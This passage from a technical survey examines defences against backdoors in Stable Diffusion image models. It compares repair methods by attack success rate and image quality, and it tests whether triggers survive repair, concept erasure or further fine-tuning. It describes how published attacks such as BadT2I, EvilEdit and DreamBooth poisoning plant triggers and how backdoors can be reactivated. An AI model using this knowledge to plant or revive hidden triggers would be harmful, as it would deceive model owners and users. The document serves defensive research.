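| First 20 per cent | 50 | 0% | 49.63 | 46.62 |

Training on all timesteps needed 200 updates to come close to the result that targeted training reached in 50, and it raised the clean FID by 9.4 points instead of 5.4. The distribution of updates explains much of this difference. If 200 updates are spread evenly over all timesteps, about 40 fall in the first fifth, close to the 50 that targeted training makes there. The other 160 do little to remove the backdoor but still change the model's ordinary behaviour.

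Targeted repair has less of an advantage if the owner can accept a trace of the backdoor. After 100 updates at all timesteps, the clean FID was 46.96, almost the same as for targeted repair, and the trigger still worked in about one generation in 20. The table also covers only one backdoor. In a separate test, widening the range of trained timesteps made the ASR and both FID scores worse, which supports using a narrow range. Repair would have to be less selective against an attack that acts over more of the sequence, as the 60 per cent range for EvilEdit suggests.

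### If a clean model is at hand, why not use that?

TNC-Detox depends on a reference model that draws the suspicious prompt correctly. Wang and colleagues argue that an image service provider that simply deployed this model in place of the backdoored one would lose its unique generation abilities, which in their scenario come from fine-tuning on private data.

The defender also needs only images from the reference model, not its weights. Checking a few images it generates from the suspicious prompt is enough, so the defender does not have to show that the model is free of all backdoors. A model could therefore serve as a reference even if it were too weak, too slow or too restrictively licensed to replace the provider's own.

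In one experiment that partly supports this, Wang and colleagues used pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 to repair backdoors in Stable Diffusion XL, a larger and newer model. The attack success rate fell to zero for both BadT2I backdoors, from 65.1 to 5.5 per cent for EvilEdit, and from 98.6 to 2.5 per cent for DreamBooth. Few owners of the larger model would accept the older one as a substitute, so repair has an advantage over replacement in this case.

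The quality scores from that experiment are harder to interpret. The FID compares the repaired model's images with those of the reference model, which here is older and weaker than Stable Diffusion XL. If training on those images had made Stable Diffusion XL reproduce some of the older model's faults, the score could have improved. A comparison with a clean copy of Stable Diffusion XL would have shown whether the repair preserved its advantages over the older model.

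In the main experiments, the reference was a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model that the researchers had backdoored. The backdoored models had no private training that would have been lost by replacing them with the reference. Replacement would have matched or beaten the repair on every measure, because a clean model's ASR is essentially zero and the FID measures distance from the reference's own images. The results show that the repair removes backdoors, but not that it is better than replacement.

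The closest thing to a test of retained abilities measures art styles. After a repair of the one-token BadT2I backdoor, the share of images in which a vision-language model recognised the requested style fell from 94 to 91 per cent for Van Gogh, from 82 to 80 per cent for Picasso and from 64 to 61 per cent for ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock tradition. These losses are small, but the public model can already produce all three styles, so the test doesn't show whether a repair preserves what a provider would care about, such as a product line or house style that exists only in its own weights.

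The DreamBooth result gives a specific reason to test this. The repair lowered that model's clean FID from 54.80, the worst of the four, to 35.11, bringing its ordinary pictures closer to those of public Stable Diffusion. In this experiment that counts as an improvement, because the attack had caused the difference. In a provider's model, some of the difference would come from deliberate fine-tuning, and the same repair could erase part of what the provider wanted to keep.

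The reference model would also fail if a suspicious prompt named a private subject it could not draw, such as a company's mascot. The owner would then have to find another prompt that activated the same backdoor.

A fair test would fine-tune a backdoored model on private subjects, repair it and measure how well it still drew them. It would also compare the repair with downloading a clean model and repeating the fine-tuning. The provider in this scenario may well still have its private data, in which case it could replace the model without losing its abilities and would spend only computing time. The case for TNC-Detox would then rest on its three-minute running time, and would be strongest for owners whose fine-tuning took a lot of computing or whose data is gone.

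## What each repair costs in image quality

Most papers on repair use FID to measure the damage to ordinary images. FID detects a general loss of quality well, but because it reduces a large set of images to one number, a repair can ruin a few subjects completely and barely change the score.

### How FID works

A pretrained image network called Inception turns each image into 2,048 numbers that describe its features. FID then summarises each set of images by the mean $\mu$ of these features and their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how widely they vary and how they vary together. For a reference set $r$ and a generated set $g$,

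$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If there were only one feature, with standard deviation $\sigma$, this would reduce to

$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

Suppose the single feature follows $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ for images from a clean model. A repair breaks a share $p$ of prompts, and the feature has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1 for images from those prompts. Across all images, the feature has a mean of $5p$ and a variance of $1 + 25p(1-p)$.

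| Share of prompts broken | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 1.12 | 0.016 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 1.48 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 1 | 2.24 | 2.53 |
| 100% | 5 | 1 | 25 |

Breaking every prompt gives an FID of 25, but breaking 1 per cent of them gives less than 0.02, about a fifteenth of the 0.25 that proportional scaling would give. This is because FID squares the shifts in the mean and the standard deviation, which makes small shifts count for very little. A repair that left the model unable to draw one breed of dog could therefore leave its FID almost unchanged.

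The choice of test prompts can hide such damage completely. Wang and colleagues measured clean FID for the EvilEdit backdoor, whose trigger is "beautiful dog", on 500 prompts that do not mention dogs. Plain "dog" is probably the concept most at risk from the repair, but their clean FID does not measure harm to it.

### Comparing scores from different papers

The same attack can have very different FID scores in two papers, even before any repair. Wang and colleagues report a clean FID of 36.28 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an EvilEdit backdoor, while Lin and colleagues report 17.67 for EvilEdit on the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5. The attackers' targets differ (a zebra and a cat), but most of the gap is probably due to how each group calculated FID.

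The evaluations used different numbers of images. Lin and colleagues generated 10,000 for each score, An and colleagues generated 2,048, and Wang and colleagues tested on 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts. Small samples inflate FID because the measured means and standard deviations of two independent sets of $n$ images differ slightly by chance, even when both sets come from the same model. In the one-feature example, this adds about $3/n$ to the score on average, which is 0.0003 for 10,000 images and 0.006 for 500. The increase for 500 images is more than a third of the score from breaking 1 per cent of the prompts. These errors accumulate over the 2,048 features in the full formula, so with a few hundred images even a perfect repair could score well above zero.

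The baseline also affects how large a change looks. A rise of 4 points is about 10 per cent of the 39.27 that a backdoored model scored before repair in Wang and colleagues' tests, but about 30 per cent of the 13.50 that the VillanDiffusion model scored in Lin and colleagues' benchmark. Elijah's published quality losses are in percentages and Diff-Cleanse's are in points, so a reader can't rank the two methods without the starting scores.

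Most papers compare the repaired model's image quality with the backdoored model's, which makes a repair look better than it is if the attack itself reduced quality. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion had an FID of 38.25 after a backdoor was planted with DreamBooth, but between 17 and 20 after the other object-replacing attacks. A repair that lowered the DreamBooth model's FID to 25 would count as a 35 per cent improvement, yet its image quality would still be clearly worse than that of the other backdoored models.

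A repair can also change clean and triggered FID by very different amounts. Wang and colleagues used UCE, which rewrites cross-attention weights, on a BadT2I backdoor with a one-token trigger. Triggered FID rose from 54 to 75, while clean FID rose from 39 to 129, so reporting only triggered FID would have missed most of the damage.

### What other measures add

FID does not depend on which prompt produced which image. If a model drew cats for dog prompts and dogs for cat prompts, its FID could stay the same. CLIP score would detect the swap because it compares each image with its own prompt.

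A repair can still damage images for a small share of prompts while barely lowering the average CLIP score. If it reduced the score from 27 to 15 on 1 per cent of prompts, the average would fall by only 0.12. The average scores of the backdoored models in Lin and colleagues' tests differ by more than that on ordinary prompts.

Unlike CLIP score, CLIP-IQA doesn't measure how well an image matches its prompt. Jha and colleagues' abstract reports a "CLIP score" of 0.7023 for their method, SAU, but this is a CLIP-IQA score. Small differences in CLIP-IQA may not reflect real differences in image quality. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues repaired a model using only half of its two-word trigger, the score was 0.7045, compared with 0.6891 when they used the full trigger. Knowing less about the trigger is unlikely to improve the images, so a gap of 0.015 over 100 prompts may well be chance.

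LPIPS measures how different two images look to a person. Lin and colleagues used it to compare each image from a backdoored model with the one a clean model made from the same prompt and starting noise. EvilEdit had a slightly better FID than a backdoor planted with Textual Inversion (17.67 against 18.44), but its LPIPS was about 30 times higher (0.1783 against 0.0055). EvilEdit changed ordinary pictures much more, without making the set as a whole look less natural. The same test would suit repairs, especially when the owner wants existing prompts to keep producing the same pictures.

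Testing concepts individually addresses the weakness in the FID example most directly. The owner lists the subjects that matter, including the trigger's closest neighbours, and checks each one. Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE this way.

Lin and colleagues extended the idea to whole prompts using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can answer questions about images. For the prompt "Three black dogs running on the beach", GPT-4o lists the details (a dog, three dogs, three black dogs, a beach), checks the picture for each, and calculates the share that are present. On clean prompts, this share was about 83 to 84 per cent for most object-replacing backdoors, but 71 per cent for the DreamBooth one. On triggered prompts, the test leaves out the object that the attacker replaces and measures the share of the remaining details that are present.

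The benchmark also shows why the success rate alone is not enough to judge a repair. After *T2IShield*'s repair, the success rate fell to zero for all five object-replacing backdoors, but accuracy on clean prompts also fell to zero. Taken literally, these figures mean that the repaired models no longer drew anything that any prompt asked for. Lin and colleagues do not explain the result. It conflicts with *T2IShield*'s own tests, in which some repaired models drew images close to normal ones, so it may come from an error in the test or the table.

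### A comparison on four backdoors

*Backdoor Sentinel* contains the most direct comparison of repairs for text triggers. Wang and colleagues applied ReFACT, UCE and their own TNC-Detox to Stable Diffusion 1.4 models with four backdoors. The table also includes the two reduced versions of TNC-Detox.

| Backdoor | Measure | Before repair | ReFACT | UCE | TNC-Detox, regression loss only | TNC-Detox, all timesteps | TNC-Detox |
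|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | ASR | 100% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 43.9% | 43.0% | 0% |
| | Clean FID | 39.27 | 39.39 | 128.50 | 44.16 | 43.15 | 43.52 |
| | Triggered FID | 54.41 | 53.12 | 75.22 | 52.19 | 51.73 | 46.26 |
| BadT2I, sentence | ASR | 100% | 74.5% | 0.1% | 54.4% | 41.8% | 0% |
| | Clean FID | 41.19 | 41.18 | 46.67 | 43.84 | 44.73 | 46.62 |
| | Triggered FID | 56.29 | 49.51 | 48.58 | 54.99 | 56.67 | 49.63 |
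| EvilEdit | ASR | 46.8% | 37.3% | 0.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% | 4% |
| | Clean FID | 36.28 | 36.76 | 112.40 | 40.70 | 48.14 | 44.36 |
| | Triggered FID | 134.46 | 148.31 | 116.13 | 94.04 | 76.52 | 60.09 |
| DreamBooth | ASR | 92.9% | 81.7% | 91.4% | 39.6% | 23.8% | 2% |
| | Clean FID | 54.80 | 54.75 | 73.27 | 39.35 | 37.88 | 35.11 |
| | Triggered FID | 179.13 | 141.09 | 159.21 | 61.33 | 45.69 | 36.01 |
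| Average | ASR | 84.9% | 48.5% | 23.2% | 39.2% | 29.7% | 1.5% |
| | Clean FID | 42.89 | 43.02 | 90.21 | 42.01 | 43.48 | 42.40 |
| | Triggered FID | 106.07 | 98.01 | 99.79 | 65.64 | 57.65 | 47.99 |

TNC-Detox is the only method that brought the ASR to 4 per cent or less on all four backdoors. Image quality worsened on three of the four models, where clean FID rose by 4.3, 5.4 and 8.1 points, or between 11 and 22 per cent. Average clean FID still fell slightly, from 42.89 to 42.40, because it fell on the DreamBooth model.

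ReFACT barely affected ordinary images on any model, but it only worked against the one-token trigger. There it left an ASR of 0.5 per cent and added 0.12 points to clean FID, while TNC-Detox added 4.25, so ReFACT was arguably the best choice for an owner who cares most about ordinary images. TNC-Detox did more to restore the images for triggered prompts. On the sentence trigger, UCE and TNC-Detox were nearly equal on all three measures. TNC-Detox had a clear advantage on EvilEdit and DreamBooth, where the other methods either left the backdoor working or seriously damaged ordinary images.

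Wang and colleagues ran this comparison on their own method, TNC-Detox, and the set-up helps it because it trains on pictures from the same clean model that serves as the reference for the FID scores. UCE and ReFACT had no such pictures to learn from. Those two methods also had to rely on a separate step to locate the trigger, and the table doesn't show how much of their failure came from that step.

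Attack success rates also depend on how success is judged. Wang and colleagues used an image classifier to decide whether the EvilEdit and DreamBooth attacks had succeeded. Lin and colleagues tested an EvilEdit model and measured a success rate of 37 per cent with a similar classifier and 61 per cent with GPT-4o. A different judge could change the percentages in this table, though probably not the gap between 2 per cent and 91 per cent on the DreamBooth backdoor.

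Lin and colleagues' benchmark provides an independent check on how much repairs harm image quality. It can't rank competing repairs, because it tests only one method that changes the weights for noise triggers (Elijah) and one for text triggers (T2IShield). On the text version of VillanDiffusion, T2IShield raised FID (lower is better) by 35.74 points, from 28.81 to 64.55.

### Why some repairs cost more

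The number of weights a repair changes partly explains how much it affects image quality. ReFACT edits a single matrix in the text encoder and never changed clean FID by more than half a point in Wang and colleagues' tests. UCE rewrites every key and value matrix in cross-attention, and clean FID rose by 5 to 89 points.

Image quality also depends on how far each weight moves. TNC-Detox makes 50 updates with Adam, a standard training algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.000005. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each update, so few weights can have moved much more than 0.00025 in total. UCE has no comparable limit, and its changes can be very large when the trigger's text vector closely resembles those of other words.

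Longer training gives ordinary behaviour more time to drift. In Lin and colleagues' tests of Elijah, FID rose by 0.36 points with repair set to 11 epochs for BadDiffusion, 1.53 with 50 epochs for VillanDiffusion and 11.65 with 500 epochs for TrojDiff. The attacks differ, so the pattern doesn't prove that training time caused the damage, but 500 epochs is a plausible reason for TrojDiff's unusually large increase.

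Restricting a repair to the affected timesteps helps mainly by reducing the number of updates needed. After 50 updates each, the targeted version of TNC-Detox had slightly higher clean FID than the version trained at every timestep on both BadT2I models, but lower clean FID on EvilEdit (44.36 against 48.14).

A repair also has more to do when the attack has destroyed the meaning of the prompt. Lin and colleagues' GPT-4o test gives an idea of how much each attack leaves intact:

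| Attack | Share of the remaining description that survives on triggered prompts |
|---|---|
| BadT2I, style | 91% |
| BadT2I, patch | 90% |
| EvilEdit | 85% |
| BadT2I, object | 82% |
| DreamBooth | 60% |
| Textual Inversion | 30% |
| Rickrolling the Artist, whole prompt | 6% |

After a patch backdoor, the repaired model already draws most of what the user described. EvilEdit leaves the scene largely intact but replaces its main subject, which this measure excludes. TNC-Detox raised clean FID for three backdoors, with the largest increase for EvilEdit. Having to teach the model a lost meaning may have contributed, but the repair also covered 60 per cent of the denoising sequence, compared with 20 per cent for the BadT2I backdoors. The experiment can't separate the two causes.

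A repair can lose little image quality even when the survival rate is low. Rickrolling leaves almost none of the user's description on triggered prompts, but putting back the original text encoder restores it. The loss depends on whether the owner still has access to a correct version of the lost behaviour.

UCE tripled EvilEdit's clean FID, from 36.28 to 112.40. Lost meaning does not explain this increase, because the clean prompts contained no dogs. Wang and colleagues write that triggered FID increased significantly, but their table shows it falling from 134.46 to 116.13. The rise in clean FID is also hard to reconcile with Gandikota and colleagues' finding that UCE could erase an ordinary object while leaving nine others almost unchanged. The damage might come from editing a phrase that an earlier attack had already altered, or from using the empty prompt as the destination, but neither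 paper tests these explanations.

How well a repair removes the backdoor depends on how accurately the owner has estimated the trigger, so a poor estimate can lower image quality for little benefit. On the DreamBooth backdoor, UCE raised clean FID by 18 points and the attack still worked 91 per cent of the time. Diff-Cleanse and SKD-CAG should carry less of this risk because both worked with a rough or partial trigger in their own tests.

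### Which models the evidence covers

The evidence on noise triggers comes mainly from small models that take no prompt. An and colleagues tested DDPMs, score-based models and latent diffusion models, with 13 samplers in total. Many of the tests used CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels across, and most of the others used photographs of faces. A rise in FID on such narrow collections is weak evidence of how a repair would affect a model that has to draw thousands of subjects.

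Nearly all the results for text triggers come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which have about a billion parameters and generate pictures 512 pixels across. *Backdoor Sentinel* also tested its repair on the larger Stable Diffusion XL, released in 2023. Average clean FID over the same four backdoors rose from 60.5 to 63.3. The increases ranged from 0.06 points for DreamBooth to 6.35 for the one-token BadT2I trigger. Triggered FID fell from 108–179 to 65–70. The FID reference is still Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the small rise in clean FID suggests that the repair did not make the larger model's ordinary output more like the older model's. The paper gives no results for UCE or ReFACT on Stable Diffusion XL.

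The same backdoor attack can be more effective on one version of Stable Diffusion than on another. When Lin and colleagues moved their attacks from version 1.5 to version 2.0, the success rate of BadT2I's object backdoor fell from 40 to 8 per cent, while EvilEdit's fell only from 61 to 53 per cent. A repair tested on one version may therefore have to remove a backdoor of quite different strength on another.

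Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 differ more fundamentally because they replace the older convolutional denoiser with a transformer and learn by flow matching. During training, the model receives a linear mixture of image and noise, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and predicts the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$, which points from the image to the noise. The sampler moves in the opposite direction to turn noise into an image.

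Wang and colleagues tested only their detector on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and only against BadT2I, citing attacks that did not suit the model and limited resources for training. For this model, the detector had to measure the change in the half-formed image between steps instead of the change in predicted noise. Its accuracy was 77 per cent for the one-token trigger and 85 per cent for the sentence trigger, compared with 94 and 91 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.4. An earlier detector, NaviT2I, did little better than guessing. They did not test TNC-Detox on this model, so these results do not show how a repair would affect its image quality.

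TNC-Detox should be simple to adapt to Stable Diffusion 3 in principle, because its regression loss would just need velocity as its target instead of noise. UCE's formula is a worse fit because it relies on text vectors that stay the same throughout generation. Stable Diffusion 3 processes text and image together and updates the text vectors from layer to layer, so they come to depend on the image and the timestep. ReFACT would have to deal with three text encoders instead of one, and correcting a single encoder might not be enough if a trigger acted through more than one.

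## Whether a trigger still works or can be found after repair

Nearly all success rates reported for repairs measure whether the attacker's trigger still produces the target. A repaired model can pass that test and still contain most of the backdoor, because the repair may have changed the model's response to that trigger without changing the weights that generate the target.

### Four ways to test a repaired model

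The simplest test is to run the original trigger again on the repaired model. Another is to change the trigger slightly, for example by repeating or rephrasing it. Rerunning trigger inversion searches the repaired model for any pattern that still leads to the target. Fine-tuning the model on harmless data or on a few poisoned samples shows whether the backdoor comes back.

For noise triggers, only a researcher who knows the attack can test the original trigger. An owner who doesn't know the attack has only the trigger recovered by inversion, which may look quite different. Testing variants of the trigger matters because backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger, as Chew and colleagues found with a paraphrase of "beautiful cat". Testing after further training matters because owners often keep fine-tuning a repaired model.

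An and colleagues (Elijah), Jiang and colleagues (Diff-Cleanse), and Wang and colleagues (TNC-Detox) all ran the original trigger on their repaired models. An and colleagues also ran a new trigger inversion on a model they had only partly repaired, and Wang and colleagues tested one kind of trigger variant, repetition. Jiang and colleagues tested each sampler separately where an attack supports several. They measured attack success after the last step of their repair, 40 epochs of fine-tuning on generated images, so their results are also a limited test of further training on harmless data. This test is useful for a pruning method because they found that backdoors tended to return after unstructured pruning. None of the three groups reports training a repaired model on poisoned samples.

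The removal rates for T2IShield, SAU and SKD-CAG were also measured with the original trigger. In some of SKD-CAG's tests, the defender knew only half of a two-word trigger during the repair, but these tests used the full trigger to check the result.

### What a success rate of zero proves

Suppose that a repaired model's true success rate is $p$ and that each generation is an independent draw. The chance of seeing no target in $n$ triggered generations is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest true rate that is compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence:

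$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 generations, the limit is about 0.3 per cent. The table gives the limit for the sample sizes in the repair papers, assuming one image per prompt for the text triggers.

| Repair | Triggered images per success rate | Highest true rate compatible with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elijah | 2,048 | 0.15% |
| Diff-Cleanse | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| TNC-Detox | 500 | 0.60% |
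| T2IShield | 100 | 3.0% |
| SKD-CAG | 100 | 3.0% |

A rate of 0.3 per cent may be harmless if the trigger only appears by accident, but it offers less protection against an attacker who can keep generating images. In 1,000 attempts, the attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of producing the target at least once.

The limit applies only to the trigger, prompts and settings in the test. For example, when Chew and colleagues tested T2IShield's repair with other triggers and long captions, a VillanDiffusion backdoor survived. Wang and colleagues found that a backdoor worked every time at each strength of classifier-free guidance they tried, but they tested the model before repair. If users can change the guidance strength, the model's owner would need to repeat the test after repair.

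The limit also assumes that the test detects every target image. Jiang and colleagues counted a fixed image as a success when its mean squared error to the target was below 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a copy of the target with every pixel brighter by 0.05 would have an error of 0.0025 and count as a failure. When the target was a class of face pictures, they used a classifier with a test accuracy of 79.65 per cent. If it missed a fifth of the target images, the limit for 1,000 generations would rise from 0.30 to about 0.37 per cent.

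### Elijah's second trigger

An and colleagues tested a model with a BadDiffusion backdoor that made it generate a hat when triggered by a stop sign. They trained it with only two of Elijah's three losses, leaving out the diffusion loss on clean images. After about 20 updates, the stop sign no longer produced the hat. But when they ran the trigger search again on the repaired model, they found another pattern that still produced it.

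Elijah's search uses no target image, and its loss depends only on the denoiser's output at timestep $T$. The new pattern was therefore not fitted to the hat, so the hat must have come from the model's weights. This means the 20 updates had changed how the model responded to some shifts in the starting noise, but it could still draw the hat from others. The change at $T$ may well have carried over to later timesteps for the stop sign, but did not carry over to every pattern that activates the backdoor.

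A repair can disable the attacker's trigger but leave other triggers that still work, as an example with two pixels shows. Suppose the backdoor responds when either pixel shifts by about 2, the attacker's trigger is $(2, 0.3)$ and the inverted trigger is $(2, 0)$. A repair trains the denoiser to ignore shifts in the first pixel. This disables the attacker's trigger, which lies almost entirely in that pixel, but $(0, 2)$ still works and a new search can find it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so far more patterns could still work after a repair.

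An and colleagues added the diffusion loss so that the other two losses could run longer with less damage to ordinary images. Because the diffusion loss contains no triggered noise, it gives no direct reason to expect the second pattern to stop working.

The near-total drops in attack success rate across 296 models show that the attackers' triggers stopped working after repair. The reported results include no new trigger inversion on models repaired with all three losses, so it is unknown whether other patterns could still produce the target images.

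One remedy would be to search for a pattern, train against it, and repeat until the search finds no pattern that produces the target. An and colleagues ran the search and the repair once per model in their main experiments, so they offer no evidence on how many rounds this would take or how much each round would reduce image quality.

The repeated search should also use a different method from the first. Elijah's search and its removal loss both work at $T$, so the search may find nothing only because the repair has changed what it measures. In the earlier one-pixel example, the trigger was 2 and Elijah's search was for an average output of 1. A repaired denoiser outputs 0 for that trigger, which gives a loss of 1.0, the same as a clean model. PureDiffusion uses the first 50 denoising steps and Diff-Cleanse uses the finished images, so either would be a more independent check. A failed search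 is still weak evidence on its own, since Elijah and TERD both missed some triggers that PureDiffusion recovered.

### When a new pattern is not the old backdoor

Finding a pattern after a repair does not prove that the repair failed, because clean models also contain natural triggers, which make their outputs alike even though no attacker planted them. The owner has to compare what the pattern produces with the attacker's target.

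If trigger inversion finds a new pattern after the repair, the owner can interpret it most easily by comparing its images with saved images that the earlier inverted trigger produced before the repair. If the new pattern produces the same target image, such as a hat, the backdoor has survived. Near-identical black frames or noise suggest a natural trigger, which does not call for another repair. A different recognisable picture is harder to interpret because it could come from a second backdoor that the first search missed.

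The comparison is less clear when the target is a class the model is supposed to draw, such as horses. A pattern that produces many horses might be a remnant of the attack or a natural tendency of the model. If the owner can obtain a clean model of the same type, running the same search on it would show how often such patterns arise without a backdoor.

### Repeating a text trigger

Wang and colleagues used TNC-Detox to repair a model with the one-token version of the BadT2I backdoor, whose trigger is an invisible character. They then put between one and five copies of the trigger into the same prompt to see whether a stronger signal would reactivate the backdoor. The success rate stayed at zero in almost every setting, but with five copies about 0.1 per cent of samples still produced the target. FID hardly changed for either clean or triggered prompts.

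The paper does not state the number of samples used for that figure. Its evaluation sets contain 500 triggered prompts per attack, and 0.1 per cent of 500 is half an image, so this test probably used more. If the figure means one success in 1,000, the true rate could be as high as about 0.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, while no successes in 1,000 would allow a rate of up to 0.3 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the test does not establish that five copies work better than one, but it does show that repetition is not an easy way to restore this backdoor.

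Repetition is also a mild change, since every prompt still contains the exact character used to train the repair. The evaluation prompts for EvilEdit included another mild variant, the plural "beautiful dogs" alongside "beautiful dog". After repair, the backdoor still succeeded in 4 per cent of images, or about 20 of 500. That rate covers both forms, which Wang and colleagues do not report separately. Synonyms would be a harder test. Testing a backdoor like SemBD's, which responds to the meaning of a whole scene, would require many descriptions of the scene that share few words.

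Wang and colleagues also checked the repaired models with their own detector, which measures how much the predicted noise changes between timesteps. The curves for triggered and clean prompts matched, which suggests that generation proceeds normally again, at least for the triggers they tested. The evidence is weaker for EvilEdit and DreamBooth, where the detector had misclassified about a quarter of prompts before the repair.

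### Concepts that return after erasure

Research on concept erasure provides more evidence about what remains in a model after a repair changes its weights, because several repairs for text triggers use erasure methods. Other researchers have tested those methods with inputs that the designers did not train against.

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) erased everyday objects such as aeroplanes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an object detector to count how often they reappeared. The unedited model drew the named object in 96.1 per cent of images.

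| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

Adversarial prompts, which are optimised to bring the erased concept back, made erased objects return much more often after ESD and UCE. Receler, which includes such prompts in its training, was unaffected. This suggests that a backdoor repair might also last better if it trained against varied triggers instead of one.

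Weng and colleagues also replaced the words with word vectors learned from pictures of the object and with starting noise computed from such pictures. When the attacker had full access to an erased model, these inputs brought the concept back in over 90 per cent of images for erasure methods that did not use adversarial training. The researchers conclude that erasure mainly disrupts the link between text and image and leaves the concept itself in the model.

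Weng and colleagues acknowledge that starting noise computed from a picture of an aeroplane already contains information about the aeroplane, so part of the result may come from the inputs. Elijah's second trigger is clearer evidence of what the weights retain, because the search that found it used no picture of the hat.

The figures do not translate directly into rates for triggers. A model learns aeroplanes from many pictures and captions, so it has many ways to produce them, but it may have few ways to produce a patch that an attacker tied to one artificial token. A model repaired against EvilEdit should also still draw zebras when asked, so the repair fails only if a zebra appears when the prompt does not ask for one.

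### Triggers that survive the erasure of their target

In two papers from 2025, an attacker plants a backdoor trigger for a concept before the model's owner erases that concept. After the erasure, the trigger makes the model generate the concept again.

*Erased but Not Forgotten* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2025) examines how such backdoors compromise erasure. In one demonstration, the model's owner erases the actor Morgan Freeman from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods, but triggers planted beforehand restore his likeness. The paper's samples indicate that backdoors planted deeper in the model are more persistent.

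*It is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 workshop) measured the effect for two concepts, Van Gogh's style and dogs. In the paper's scenario, an attacker publishes pictures of the concept with a small trigger patch, and a model's owner unknowingly fine-tunes the model on them. The owner later erases the concept with ESD, EraseDiff (another training method) or RECE (a closed-form edit). The table shows how often the concept came back, first with the image trigger and then with a baseline attack using adversarial prompts.

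| Model and erased concept | ESD | EraseDiff | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Van Gogh | 91% / 91% | 85% / 84% | 82% / 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, dogs | 55% / 43% | 35% / 35% | 23% / 22% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, Van Gogh | 84% / 88% | 84% / 84% | 72% / 72% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, dogs | 39% / 33% | 32% / 30% | 16% / 15% |

The two attacks score about the same almost everywhere, so much of the effect may come from incomplete erasure in general rather than from the trigger specifically. In some cases the trigger seems to add nothing. Without a trigger, RECE was 78 per cent accurate at forgetting dogs in Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the remaining 22 per cent of images showed dogs, the 23 per cent return rate with the trigger is almost the same. The evidence that the trigger survives is much stronger for ESD on the same model, where forgetting was 95 per cent accurate and the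 trigger brought dogs back 55 per cent of the time.

Huang and colleagues also compared the noise that three models predict for triggered inputs. The poisoned model's predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.978 with those of the erased model, and 0.854 with those of a model fine-tuned without the images to be forgotten. They take this as a sign that the erased model still behaves like the poisoned one. But the erased model is an edited copy of the poisoned one, so the two should resemble each other on most inputs. Repeating the comparison without the trigger would show whether the resemblance is related to the backdoor.

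Their theoretical argument is less convincing. It concerns the change in loss that the erasure causes on a triggered input $\tilde{x}$:

$$\Delta = L(\tilde{x};\, \theta_{\text{erased}}) - L(\tilde{x};\, \theta_{\text{poisoned}})$$

A large $\Delta$ is not by itself evidence that the backdoor survived, because an erasure that changed nothing would leave the trigger fully effective and give $\Delta = 0$. Huang and colleagues, who derive bounds on the size of $\Delta$, nevertheless treat a larger value as a sign of a more effective trigger.

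In both papers the owner erases the concept, whereas most backdoor repairs aim at the trigger. Huang and colleagues consider both an owner who has noticed the suspicious samples and one who is only answering a deletion request from the attacker. Their results are most relevant to an owner who tries to disable a backdoor by erasing its target. For example, an owner who finds that a hidden trigger produces a certain celebrity might erase the celebrity and assume the backdoor is gone. The model could then stop generating the celebrity from ordinary prompts but still do so with the trigger.

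### Further training and dormant backdoors

Weng and colleagues cite George and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning a model on a few samples was enough to revive concepts that an earlier edit had erased.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) reported in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* that backdoors often lay dormant in defended image classifiers and that a slightly altered trigger could reactivate them. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* that defended classifiers quickly relearned a backdoor from very few poisoned samples.

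How far this carries over to diffusion models is uncertain. A classifier makes one decision, so a small remaining response to the trigger may be enough to change the label. A diffusion model reaches the target over many timesteps, and a weak response might fade before then. But Elijah's second trigger shows that at least one partly repaired diffusion model kept a complete path to the target.

TNC-Detox changes each weight only slightly, so a small change in the wrong direction during later training might undo the repair. Structural pruning and replacing a poisoned text encoder should leave less of the backdoor for later training to restore, because they discard weights instead of adjusting them.

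Training a repaired model on poisoned samples can test whether part of the backdoor remains, but the test needs a clean model for comparison because a clean model can learn a backdoor too. For example, if the clean model needs about 200 updates to learn it and the repaired model needs only 10, the repaired model probably kept part of the original backdoor. If both need about 200, the test gives no evidence that any of it remains.
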